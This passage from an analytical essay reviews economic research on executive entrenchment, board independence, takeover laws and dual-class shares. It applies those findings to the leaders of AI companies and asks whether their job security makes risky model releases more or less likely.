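OpenAI's staff revolt fits this account well, but it doesn't show that Altman deliberately created that dependence. Any chief executive who recruits well and keeps promises ends up with loyal staff, and owners usually want that. Contracts for computing power, the largest commitments these companies make, probably do less to protect a particular leader. A competent successor could use the same data centres, unless the supplier has made its support conditional on the leader staying.

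As one remedy, Shleifer and Vishny suggest that the board could give the chief executive some protection from rivals, or generous severance pay, so that he has less reason to spend the company's money on protecting his job. By this argument, a founder with supervoting shares may waste less money than a hired manager who keeps trying to make himself indispensable.

### Bargaining for a weaker board

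A chief executive who has done well can also bargain for weaker supervision. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models a board that revises its opinion of the chief executive based on the company's results. The board can replace him if the results are bad, but if they are good it wants to keep him, so he can bargain over his pay and over who fills vacant board seats. The board then decides whether to take a second, closer look at his ability, which could still lead to his dismissal. It is less likely to do so if more of its members are his friends.

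A chief executive's bargaining power comes from how good he seems compared with his possible successors. He values a friendly board because it protects a job he enjoys. Directors concede this more easily than pay, because a dollar of extra pay costs the company a dollar, while one slightly friendlier director barely changes how well the board works. The combined effect of several such bargains may be larger.

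Data from 1920 to 2011 fit the model. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) found that boards became more independent when the chief executive changed and less independent the longer he stayed, especially after strong results. Chief executives also became more likely to chair the board as their tenure grew. Supervision didn't necessarily get worse, since a board may reasonably monitor a chief executive less closely once he has proved himself.

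A board in this model judges its chief executive by the company's financial results, which are a poor guide to how much danger the company has created for outsiders, particularly when accidents are rare. If one chief executive skips safety tests and nothing goes wrong, and another makes the same profits by managing well, both earn a friendlier board.

Altman's return to OpenAI was an extreme case of this bargaining, because he made a new board a condition of coming back. Anthropic's trust removes a majority of board seats from such bargaining, at least formally.

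### Telling a strict board less

If shareholders respond by insisting on strict directors, the chief executive may tell those directors less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board that both advises and supervises the chief executive. Shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's options, often something nobody else knows, and decides whether to tell the directors. The directors gather some information of their own and choose how closely to supervise him. If the supervision succeeds, the board picks the project; otherwise, he picks it with the board's advice.

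A manager who shares information with the board gets better advice but is more likely to be overruled. Suppose he values the advice at 6 and control of the decision at 20. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance that it overrules him by 10 percentage points, he expects to lose 2 and gain 6, so he shares it. If sharing it with a strict board raises the chance by 40 points, he expects to lose 8 and gain 6, so he keeps quiet. Shareholders may therefore do better with the friendly board.

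CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a later model in which shareholders who want better communication typically choose a friendly board and also give the chief executive a generous share grant, which curbs his desire to build an empire. In that model, friendly boards are associated with chief executives who start out knowing much more than their directors, as leaders of AI laboratories do.

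The case for friendly boards is much weaker when the information is about danger. A chief executive with an alarming test result may have little use for the board's advice and strongly want to decide for himself. If the advice in the example is worth only 1 to him, he expects to lose 2 by telling even the friendly board, so he keeps quiet there too. Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board depends on the chief executive for information about the company. But OpenAI's directors got their most important evidence about Altman from Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. If safety staff can report straight to the directors, a strict board can still be well informed.

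Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the board's jobs of advising and supervising the chief executive, as several European countries do by having a supervisory board apart from the management board. The chief executive can then speak freely to his advisers, because they don't supervise him. Adams and Ferreira found that shareholders sometimes do better with separate boards and sometimes with a single board.

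Hermalin and Weisbach (2007) argue in *Transparency and Corporate Governance* that disclosure beyond some level lowers profits, even if it costs nothing to produce and rivals learn nothing from it. Their measure is profit, so the best level of disclosure for the public could well be higher than the best level for shareholders.

A chief executive can also keep control through the projects he chooses. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) shows that he may entrench himself by choosing "complex" projects, which he understands much better than the board does. The paper divides directors into monitors, who try to find out what the chief executive knows, and advisers, who bring knowledge he lacks. A board of mostly monitors has little knowledge of its own, so it is more willing to let him decide and then check his work, while a board with many advisers is more likely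 to make the decision itself. A chief executive whose aims differ sharply from the shareholders' may therefore want more monitors than they do, because he would accept the scrutiny in order to keep the decision.

Safety committee members without expertise in AI can check whether management followed its procedures, but they will find it harder to judge for themselves whether a model is safe. That decision is then likely to stay with management, however diligent the members are.

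### The quiet life and the long bet

Economists disagree about how job security changes managers' behavior. One view, which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, is that secure managers avoid effort and risk. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, but a chief executive has only one job. He may gain a little if a risky project succeeds, but he faces a few difficult years if it fails. If nobody pushes him, he avoids both risky projects and painful decisions such as closing a factory.

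Stein (1988), in *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia*, gives a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a company worth 100 could spend 10 on research that will eventually bring in 25. Its true value would rise to 115, but this year's profit would fall by 10, and shareholders can't easily tell research spending from bad management. If the share price drops to 85, a bidder could offer 95 and get a company worth 115. A manager who fears this cancels the research to keep profits up. In Stein's model, the size of the effect depends on what shareholders believe, how much bidders know about the company and how much its managers care about staying in control. A manager whom no bidder could remove would not have this reason to cancel the research.

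*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models how companies can persuade people to try new methods. A manager works for two periods, and in each he can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new one whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The new method is less likely to work the first time, but if it does, he learns that it is probably better than the old one and can use it again.

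Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10% of the time. A manager who sticks to the familiar method can expect 1.00 successes over two periods. One who tries the new method first, and returns to the familiar one if it fails, can expect 1.04. Trying the new method is better for the company, but it fails in the first period 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the familiar method. A manager who will lose his job after one failure therefore has reason to stick to the familiar method.

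Manso found that the best way to encourage experiments is to tolerate or even reward early failure and to pay well for long-run success. Entrenchment can help by making a promise of job security believable, much as university tenure does. But Manso also found that the threat of dismissal sometimes helps. If the new method takes only a little more effort than the familiar one, the manager is mainly tempted to shirk, and fear of losing the job keeps him working. If it takes a lot more effort, he is mainly tempted to fall back on the familiar method, and the same fear makes that more likely.

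The quiet-life view may be right about managers who ease off when their jobs are secure, and Stein's about managers who become short-sighted when they fear losing their jobs.

Security alone probably doesn't produce bold decisions. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011), participants whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and were more likely to find a new business strategy, than those on standard performance pay or a fixed wage. The fixed wage protected people from the consequences of failure but gave them no reward for success. The effect of job protection also seems to depend on the kind of work people do. IESE Business School reports that job protection has raised innovation among general employees, while a comparison of states with different dismissal laws found a different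 pattern among professional inventors.

The quiet life doesn't seem to fit the founders of AI companies, who mostly have a great deal to gain from success. Stein and Manso suggest that founders with secure positions will make long-term bets, which could be good or bad for safety. Five years of research into controlling AI systems is a long-term bet, and so is a race to build the most powerful system first. Manso's advice to tolerate failure also assumes that the company bears the consequences, as it does when a research project leads nowhere, whereas a release that injures thousands of people mostly harms outsiders.

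### When outsiders bear most of the loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when external harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists among the reasons companies take too little care that they can be *judgment-proof*, meaning their assets could not cover the damage they might do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that, in the extreme case where nobody pays for the failures of unchecked AI systems, companies cut their spending on checking as far as they can.

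A second invented example shows where the chief executive's job matters. A release has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of causing an accident that does 1,000 of harm, of which the company pays 50. The company expects to gain 9.5 and lose 2.5, a net gain of 7, so shareholders who care only about money want the release. Society expects to gain the same 9.5 but lose 50, a net loss of 40.5.

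Suppose the chief executive owns 1% of the company and values his job at 2. His stake gains 0.07 from the release. If he would be dismissed after an accident, he also expects to lose 5% of 2, or 0.10. That leaves him 0.03 worse off, so he holds the model back. If no accident could get him dismissed, he keeps the 0.07 gain and releases it. With these figures, entrenchment makes the leader more dangerous to the public because it removes the fear of dismissal, which would have deterred the release when the company's legal liability did not.

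The result is easy to reverse by changing the assumptions. For each change, the table shows how much the chief executive gains by releasing the model instead of holding it back. He releases it if the gain is positive.

| Change to the example | Chief executive who can lose the job | Chief executive who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.03 | +0.07 |
| He owns 2% of the company | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| The board dismisses him after only half of accidents | +0.02 | +0.07 |
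| The company pays 250 for an accident | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Holding back carries a 10% risk of dismissal | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| The same 10% risk, and he also feels 0.2% of society's expected loss as his own | +0.09 | −0.01 |

A larger stake gives the leader more to gain from the release, so it takes a stronger threat of dismissal to stop him. With a 1% stake, he holds back only if the job is worth more than 1.4 to him. A founder with 13% of the company would have to value the job at more than 18 to hold back. Larger stakes reduce wasteful investment in Shleifer and Vishny's model because the owners bear the loss, but here they make the release more likely because outsiders bear most of the loss.

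The threat of dismissal also has to be credible. In the example, the board has to remove the chief executive after more than 70% of accidents, and boards that watched OpenAI's directors back down in 2023 may doubt they could do that. Higher liability is more dependable. If the company had to pay more than 190 for an accident, the release would lose money, and even a chief executive whom nobody could remove would hold the model back to protect the value of his shares.

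The last two rows of the table show the case for insulating a careful leader. If a board punishes delay, a removable chief executive who cares about the harm still releases the model because he fears for his job, while a secure one who cares equally holds it back. Security makes this difference only if he cares at least a little. In the row above those two, he doesn't care, and he releases the model whether or not his job is secure.

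Much therefore depends on whether a leader is more likely to lose the job for causing an accident or for being slow, and there are reasons to worry that slowness is the greater threat. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories said that progress was too fast and none of them could slow down alone. It defines control as resting with someone who can stop a system and has something to lose by not stopping it.

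Rivalry, however, is a different pressure from fear of dismissal. Musk publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, and nobody at SpaceX can dismiss Musk. If he still feels unable to slow down, the cause is not a lack of job security. Leaders also have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals, so their statements are weak evidence of what drives them.

The example also assumes that the chief executive knows the true odds of an accident. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry with many venture-backed startups. If the chief executive believes the chance of an accident is 1% instead of 5%, he expects to gain 0.07 from the release even if he would lose his job over an accident. The threat of dismissal does little to deter a leader who doesn't expect an accident. The board would have to see the test results itself and stop the release, which it can't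 do if he has withheld them.

Entrenchment probably matters most for medium-sized accidents. Small accidents do little harm, and an accident large enough to bankrupt the company would put even an entrenched leader out of a job. But after an accident that badly harms outsiders without bankrupting the company, a leader risks losing the job only if someone can remove them.

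## What happened to risk when laws shielded managers from takeover

In the 1980s, US state legislatures made it harder to replace the managers of some companies but not others. This was close to an experiment on job security, and economists have been comparing the two groups of companies ever since.

In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company's shares directly from its shareholders against the board's wishes, then usually replaces the managers. Bidders often borrowed most of the price and repaid it by selling parts of the company. *Business combination laws* made this harder by requiring anyone who bought more than a set stake, typically 10% to 20%, without the board's prior approval to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Between 1985 and 1997, 33 states adopted such laws.

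### How researchers isolated the effect of the laws

A state's takeover law covers companies incorporated in that state, wherever they operate. Bertrand and Mullainathan used this to test the quiet-life theory, which holds that secure managers avoid effort and hard decisions. They give the example of two plants in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company. Both plants face the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, because Delaware passed a law in 1988 and California passed none.

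Suppose hourly pay rises from $10.00 to $10.60 at the Delaware company's plant, and from $10.00 to $10.47 at the other. Without the law, pay at the first plant would probably also have risen by 47 cents, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining 13 cents, or 1.3%. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if pay at the two plants would have risen by the same amount without the law.

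Bertrand and Mullainathan made this comparison across all the states at once. They matched the Census Bureau's records of manufacturing plants to the accounts of about 1,000 companies, for a total of 224,188 annual plant records from 1976 to 1995. They adjusted for permanent differences between plants or companies, nationwide changes each year and, in most tests, conditions in the plant's own state.

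| Outcome | Typical level | Change after a law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' pay | $7.61 an hour | +1.3% |
| Pay in head offices and other support offices | Not given | About +4% |
| Chance that a company closes or sells a given plant in a year | 9% | −2.5 percentage points |
| Chance that a plant is new to the company that year | 6% to 7% | −1.9 percentage points |
| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | Middle of the range | −1.3 percentiles |
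| Return on capital | 21% | −0.8 percentage points |

Managers shielded from takeover opened fewer plants and closed fewer, and their companies stayed about the same size. Managers who wanted to build empires would have opened more. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager wanted to avoid difficult decisions, such as facing down a union over a closure, and perhaps raised workers' pay to prevent conflict.

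Bertrand and Mullainathan also checked whether anything unusual happened before the laws passed, since that would cast doubt on the laws as the cause. Pay, closures and productivity showed nothing unusual. But openings were 1.7 percentage points higher than normal in the year before a law, so the companies it would protect were already behaving differently from the others. The fall in return on capital also shrank to 0.2 points once the analysis allowed for different trends at large and small plants.

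### Managers who worked hard to be safe

A company can become steadier because its managers are lazy or because they are working to protect themselves. In *Playing it Safe?* (2014; journal version 2016), Gormley and Matsa tried to tell these motives apart by studying acquisitions. Acquisitions take a lot of work, so a manager who only wanted a quiet life would buy fewer companies.

One study covered US companies from 1976 to 2006, excluding regulated utilities. After a business combination law took effect, the volatility of a protected company's share price fell by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5% of its earlier level. Its cash holdings rose by 13%. It also made about 27% more acquisitions than unprotected companies in the same state and industry, and two-thirds of the extra deals were outside its main industry. The targets tended to be large businesses that produced plenty of cash.

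For example, a toolmaker whose sales collapse in every recession might buy a breakfast cereal company. The toolmaker's shareholders gain little, because they could have bought shares in a cereal company themselves, but the chief executive gets a steadier company and a safer job. Investors seem to have recognised this, as buyers' share prices fell by an average of 1.2% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement.

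The extra deals outside a company's industry came from companies with above-average debt, weak cash flow or a higher risk of bankruptcy. Only companies whose managers owned relatively large stakes made them, and chief executives under 55 made the most. Companies often give managers larger stakes so that they will act in shareholders' interests. Here a large stake seems to have made managers more anxious to protect their own wealth, which was tied to one company, and this cost shareholders money.

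Over ten years, 53% of all chief executives in the comparison left their jobs, but the rate was 8.3 percentage points lower among those who had increased their acquisitions. The deals may have protected them, but Gormley and Matsa acknowledge that the managers who made deals may already have been the most entrenched.

These results conflict with those of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that protected companies bought fewer plants and did not diversify more. Gormley and Matsa attribute the difference to the older statistical method. When they applied it to their own data, the rise in acquisitions was about half as large and could have been due to chance. One of their corrections was to stop adjusting for company size. Acquisitions make a company larger, so adjusting for size hides part of the effect.

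Low (2009), in *Managerial risk-taking behavior and equity-based compensation*, reached a similar conclusion from a different event. Delaware's courts strengthened takeover defences in the mid-1990s, and managers of companies incorporated there cut risk by 6% in response. The cuts reduced shareholders' wealth and came mainly from companies whose chief executives had little to gain from a more volatile share price. Companies then gave their managers stronger incentives to take risks. Other finance researchers dispute whether the rulings changed takeover protection as suddenly as this comparison requires.

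### Fewer patents or more

If protected managers avoid risk, they should also do less research. *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (Atanassov 2013) found that companies in states with these laws produced fewer patents than other companies, and that later patents cited each of them less often. Most of the drop came two or more years after a law passed, about when cuts to research would show up in the patent record.

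Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian (2018) found the opposite for defences that companies had adopted themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does Private Firm Innovation Affect Anti-Takeover Provisions in Corporate Charters?* (2018) compares the two results. Founders of innovative companies can often insist on keeping control. Google and Facebook, for example, were already inventive when they went public with dual-class shares. Simply comparing companies with and without defences would therefore reveal little about whether defences affect innovation. Chemmanur and Tian instead compared companies where shareholders narrowly approved dropping a defence with companies where they narrowly rejected it. These companies should be much alike, so a later difference in patents is easier to attribute to the defence.

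Both results could be right. Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian, in *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, found that companies innovated most when takeovers were easy or when the law was strict enough to deter them, and least in between. A half-protected manager still fears losing the company but can't count on a takeover that pays well. In a review of the research, Karpoff and Wittry report that the costs and benefits of takeover defences vary between companies and over one company's life. Stein's theory, in which managers cancel good research for fear of a cheap bid, may therefore fit a young research company, while the quiet-life theory fits an old manufacturer.

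### Whether the laws protected anyone

The corporate lawyers Catan and Kahan (2014) raised a more basic objection in *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes*. They argued that the laws hardly changed the takeover threat because boards already had a stronger defence, the *poison pill*. A pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. If a bidder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares and the others buy 80 more, the bidder's stake falls from 20% to 11%. A board can adopt a pill in a day without asking shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court approved pills in 1985, three years before the state passed its business combination law.

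Catan and Kahan also re-examined three published studies and found omitted factors, large-scale coding errors or badly chosen statistical models. The results disappeared when they corrected these problems.

Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, accepted part of this criticism. They argued that a law's effect depends on a company's existing defences, the state's other takeover laws and court rulings. They also pointed out that some companies had lobbied for the laws that protected them. Accounting for these factors substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. But they did not accept that the laws were redundant, because directors who use a poison pill may damage their own careers.

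Baker (2025), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, reproduced their estimates using data from 1976 to 1995. The table gives changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time if the laws had no effect.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | With other laws, rulings and lobbying included |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | −1.7* | −0.8 |
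| Capital spending, as a share of assets | +0.3* | +0.2 |
| Growth in plant and equipment | −1.6* | −0.8 |
| Growth in assets | −4.4* | −4.1* |
| Cash, as a share of assets | −0.8* | −0.5 |
| Overheads, as a share of assets | +1.8* | +1.1* |
| Debt, as a share of assets | +2.3* | +2.0* |

The second column doesn't capture the full change in profits, because Karpoff and Wittry found a further fall in return on assets after a 1989 appeals court ruling upheld the laws. Two rows also don't fit the picture of cautious managers. Cash fell as a share of assets, although Gormley and Matsa found that total cash holdings rose over a longer period. Debt went up, which makes a company riskier, but other studies of much the same laws had different results. Gormley and Matsa found no significant change in debt, and Garvey and Hanka found in 1999 that protected companies cut it.

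To test the estimates, Baker first corrected a known flaw in the standard database of company accounts, which lists a company's latest state of incorporation for every earlier year. The correction changed the estimates little. He then looked separately at each year before and after a law passed. For most outcomes, the gap between protected and unprotected companies either did not open when the law passed or had begun to open earlier.

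Baker also corrected an error that arises when states pass laws at different times. Suppose a law cuts investment by 1 in the year it passes and by another 1 each year after that. State A passes it in 1986 and State B in 1989. Between 1988 and 1989, investment falls by 1 in both states, so a researcher who uses State A as the comparison finds no effect. In other cases this error can reverse the sign of an effect. Baker compared newly protected companies only with companies that no law yet covered, and found little evidence that business combination laws changed any of the seven outcomes. He reached the same conclusion in a November 2025 version, retitled *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*.

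The number of studies is another reason for doubt. Karpoff and Wittry counted 81 papers that relied on these laws. If researchers tested 81 outcomes that the laws did not affect, about four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and journals prefer to publish results that pass.

But Baker did not test share price volatility, acquisitions, patents, pay or plant closures, so his methods have not been applied to the main findings on risk. Gormley and Matsa's finding that protected managers made their companies safer at shareholders' expense is the most likely to hold up. They found no rise in acquisitions before the laws, and their results held when they adjusted for other takeover laws and left out companies that had lobbied. In part of their analysis they also gave each year's newly protected companies a separate comparison group, much as Baker did, though it could include companies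 that an earlier law already covered. Low's result agrees with theirs but depends on the disputed rulings. The quiet-life finding on profits is much weaker, and Atanassov's finding on patents remains contested.

Even the surviving finding is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' objection. If poison pills already protected managers, the laws added no security and gave managers no reason to change. In that case, Baker's results also do not show that secure and insecure managers behave alike, because no study of the laws could measure the effect of security.

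### Which AI leaders resemble these managers

No leading AI developer is exposed to the kind of takeover these laws were meant to stop. At each of the largest, most of the directors are chosen by the founders or by a body charged with protecting the company's mission. The more general idea that hired managers become more careful with the company's money when they have less fear of dismissal could still apply.

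Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, is the closest match. He is a hired manager with less than 1% of the votes at a large, profitable company with many established products. Among the large companies in a sample that Bertrand and Mullainathan cite, 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company. But Pichai answers to two founders who can replace him, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, rather than to a possible bidder. If they stopped paying attention, the quiet-life theory would predict fewer bold launches. That could reduce the danger to the public, but a quiet-life manager also avoids confrontations such as stopping a release that hundreds of colleagues have worked on.

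Sam Altman resembles these managers in having no block of votes to protect him, but his company is young, fast-growing and privately held. OpenAI also depends on investors to pay for its computing power, and in Gormley and Matsa's study, the managers who reduced risk were those at financially weak companies. Manufacturers did this by buying steady businesses, but an AI developer could do it by releasing a model early to secure revenue, which would lower the company's financial risk while increasing the risk to the public.

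Dario Amodei falls in between. His stake of about 2% is typical of a hired manager, but he shares control of the general vote with six other founders. The directors whom the trust elects could still dismiss him if they acted together.

Unlike these managers, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk controlled the votes from the start, so a law against takeovers would have changed nothing for them. Gormley and Matsa found that managers with large stakes were the cautious ones, but the effect appeared at companies in some danger of failing. It may not apply to Zuckerberg, who owns 13% of Meta, because Meta is very profitable. Its heavy spending on AI has alarmed investors, whereas the cautious managers hoarded cash and bought steady businesses. Mira Murati and Liang Wenfeng, whose reported control of their companies is just as firm, are in the same position as Zuckerberg and Musk.

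The age of the company matters too. The laws mostly covered established businesses, and the plants Bertrand and Mullainathan studied were all in manufacturing. The leading AI developers, apart from Alphabet and Meta, are young companies that depend on research, so Chemmanur and Tian's result may be the better guide. If it applies, secure founders would invest more in research, but that research could make AI systems either more powerful or safer.

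The risks these managers took or avoided fell mostly on shareholders. A few studies of the same laws come closer to measuring effects on other people by looking at compliance with workplace safety rules or at environmental innovation. Amore and Bennedsen (2016) found that environmental patents made up a smaller share of innovation at protected companies. That suggests managers with less to fear from investors did not use their freedom to protect outsiders, but the evidence depends on the same disputed laws.

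## Risk in founder-controlled companies, in companies with powerful chief executives, and in banks

State takeover laws changed some managers' job security regardless of what those managers were like. Most other research on leaders and risk compares companies that already differ, such as those still run by their founders and those that are not. These comparisons include the founders and large owners whom the takeover studies mostly left out. But companies and leaders choose each other, so a difference in risk may come from the kind of company that keeps its founder rather than from anything the founder does.

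### Powerful chief executives and extreme results

A chief executive who decides alone should produce more extreme results, both good and bad, than a group would. Suppose any one executive approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If the chief executive decides alone, the company approves projects at those rates. If two colleagues must also agree, and all three judge independently, the company approves only 0.8% of the bad projects but also only 51% of the good ones.

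Adams, Almeida and Ferreira tested this idea in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), using data on 336 large US companies from 1992 to 1999. They treated chief executives as more powerful if they had founded the company, were the only executive on the board, or combined the top job titles.

Share prices were about 22% more volatile at companies run by their founders, after adjustments for industry, size, age, debt and the chief executive's own stake. The other two measures of a chief executive's power had weaker effects. When Adams and colleagues combined all three, the fifth of companies with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers. On average, powerful chief executives did no worse than others. Their effect on variability was close to zero in industries that leave managers little choice, such as petroleum products,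 and strong in those that leave them a lot, which surely include AI development.

Adams and colleagues found little sign that volatile companies hand more power to their chief executives, which would produce the same pattern. Extreme results did not predict that a chief executive would become the only executive on the board, but that change did predict extreme results. They also used founders' deaths to estimate the effect, since a dead founder cannot be chief executive and the death should not otherwise affect volatility years later. This gave an effect about four times as large, enough to nearly double the average company's volatility. An effect that large is hard to believe, and companies whose founders have died may be less volatile for reasons that the adjustments missed.

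There are other reasons to doubt that powerful chief executives make companies more volatile. Zheng found that companies dismiss these leaders less often in uncertain times, and that they perform better without being paid more. Zheng concludes that boards keep them because they are useful, not because they are entrenched. If boards want powerful leaders when times are uncertain, some of the link between power and volatility runs from volatility to power. Research has even found that investors react less strongly, whether positively or negatively, to acquisitions by powerful chief executives.

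Power over decisions is also different from entrenchment. Adams and colleagues acknowledged that their measures might not capture entrenchment. Their closest measure was whether the chief executive helped choose new directors, which happened in 40% of cases and had no connection with volatility. Their result is mainly about how many people shape a decision, so it is relevant to OpenAI, where the chief executive has the final say on releases.

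Shareholders can accept extreme results more easily than the public can. An investor who owns shares in fifty companies can offset one founder's failure with another's success, but people harmed by a dangerous AI model gain nothing from the success of a different model. In the example above, a company that rejects half its good projects might go out of business, but if the bad projects could injure thousands of people, the public might still prefer that company to one whose chief executive decides alone. The benefit of having several executives decide depends on their judging independently, because three executives who rely on the same misleading briefing will make the same mistake.

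### Founders who spend more

Founders also invest more than their successors. In *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, Fahlenbrach (2009) studied 2,327 large US companies from 1992 to 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive at some point. He compared each company's spending under its founder with its spending under a successor.

| Yearly spending, as a share of assets | Average company | Extra under a founder | Increase relative to the average |
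|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 5.3% | 1.2 percentage points | About 22% |
| Buildings, equipment and other capital | 6.2% | 2.4 percentage points | About 38% |

The figure for capital spending is less certain, and a gap that large would arise by chance a little more than 5% of the time.

Comparing a company under its founder with the same company under later chief executives removes many differences, such as industry. But the founder almost always comes first, and young companies tend to invest heavily and then slow down, whoever runs them. Fahlenbrach adjusted for sales, market value and calendar year, which probably captures only part of that slowdown. A board may also replace a founder because it has already decided to spend less. He also tried a method that used facts such as whether the company bore its founder's name, and estimated that founders spent an extra 15.5%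 of assets on capital. That is two and a half times the average company's entire capital budget, so it is too large to take literally.

Founders do not seem to have wasted the money. Their companies' shares beat a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year, or 4.4% after more detailed adjustments. Founders made more acquisitions than other chief executives, but 61% of these were in their own industry, compared with 53% for the others. By contrast, the protected managers whom Gormley and Matsa studied bought steady businesses in other industries to make their jobs safer. *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) is less favorable to founders, finding that the differences between their policies and those of professional managers have offsetting effects on a company's total value.

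### Companies with unequal votes

A founder whose shares carry extra votes seems the clearest case of an entrenched leader, but many companies with two classes of shares (dual-class companies) have no such founder. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reviews research by Laura Field and Michelle Lowry on companies that went public in the US between 1988 and 2017. The chief executive controlled less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of the dual-class companies, and a parent company held the extra votes in about 22%.

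Chief executives of dual-class companies do not last longer than those of companies with equal votes. Adams and Ferreira followed 3,290 companies that went public from 2000 to 2025. Over the next ten years, the chief executive at the time of listing could expect to stay 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 years at a company with equal votes. Among founders, the gap between the two types of company was seven weeks, well within the margin of error. But founders stayed 1.12 years longer than other chief executives, whatever the voting structure.

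A founder's position may therefore rest more on staff loyalty, reputation or the size of their stake than on extra votes. But length of service is a crude measure of security, because a founder with a majority of the votes may leave early out of boredom and one without a majority may stay because they are doing well. Very long tenures are also rare in the data, and Adams and Ferreira could confirm only 21 founders who were still chief executive eleven years after a dual-class listing.

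#### Ownership and votes

Dual-class companies let researchers study insiders' share of ownership separately from their share of the votes, though the two usually go together. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of such companies in the US. In simple comparisons, companies were worth more when insiders owned a larger share, and worth less when insiders held more of the votes.

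Companies choose their voting structure, so Gompers and colleagues looked for traits that would predict dual-class shares without affecting a company's value, such as having a person's name in the company's name. With this method, the effect of votes on value almost disappeared, and only the effect of ownership held up in every test. Adams and Ferreira doubt that using the name works, because such a name often means that a founder or family is still involved, which could affect value directly.

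Insiders in the sample owned about 40% of their companies on average and held about 60% of the votes. Musk owns about 42% of SpaceX, which is close to that average. Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta, and the voting shares of Page and Brin come to about 6% of Alphabet. If owning more of a company makes controllers more careful with its money, Zuckerberg, Page and Brin have less reason to be careful than the typical insider in the study, and they would still have most of the votes if they made bad decisions.

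#### Returns since listing

Dual-class listings have recently become common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted three among 53 technology companies that went public in 2014 and 14 among 38 in 2015. He also calculated average shareholder returns over the three years after listing for companies that listed from 1980 to 2024.

| Type of company | Number | Three-year return | Compared with the whole market | Compared with similar companies |
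|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, one class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, one class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

Companies with dual-class shares had much better returns in technology and slightly better returns elsewhere. The gap in technology may reflect founders' bargaining power. According to research that Adams and Ferreira review, founder-controlled listings increased because founders who had other ways to raise money could demand more votes. Investors accept unequal votes most readily from the companies they most want to invest in, and those companies might have done just as well with equal votes.

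Share returns also depend on what investors already expected. If investors expect a founder to waste money, they pay less for the shares at the start, and later returns look normal. Scott Smart and his co-authors found this pattern among companies that listed in the 1990s. Dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings but did not do unusually badly afterwards. Average returns do not show how widely results varied.

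#### Families who could sell without losing control

One study in Adams and Ferreira's review measures risk directly. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012) examined 142 established US companies, many of them controlled by their founding families, that switched from one class of shares to two between 1978 and 1998. The switch let insiders sell shares while keeping control. Companies whose insiders sold at least 2% of the company invested more and became more profitable. Their earnings and share prices had been unusually steady, but became about as volatile as those of their industries.

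A family whose entire fortune is in one company has good reason to avoid risk. Once it has sold some shares, it can withstand an occasional bad year, and it no longer has to worry that selling will cost it control. However, the families chose when to switch, and some may have done so because they already planned to expand. Several founders of AI developers, including Zuckerberg, are in a position similar to that of these families after the switch.

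### Owners who want more risk than managers

John, Litov and Yeung (2008), in *Corporate Governance and Risk‐Taking*, found that companies in countries with better legal protection for investors took more risk and grew faster. They argued that managers who can use a company for their own benefit avoid risk to protect those benefits. Better legal protection leaves managers with less to lose, they argued, so they make riskier investments that are worth more to shareholders. Those countries differ in many other ways, such as wealth and the quality of their courts, so the laws may not explain all of the gap.

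Their second reason was that where investors are weak, lenders, organised workers and governments can push companies to take less risk to protect their own interests. This costs shareholders money because it blocks profitable projects. It looks different from the public's side, because these groups often bear the losses when a project goes wrong, and they may be the only ones with a reason to object on safety.

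#### Why bank shareholders like risk

Within this literature, the bank studies are the most relevant to harm outside the company. Governments insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so taxpayers bear part of the losses.

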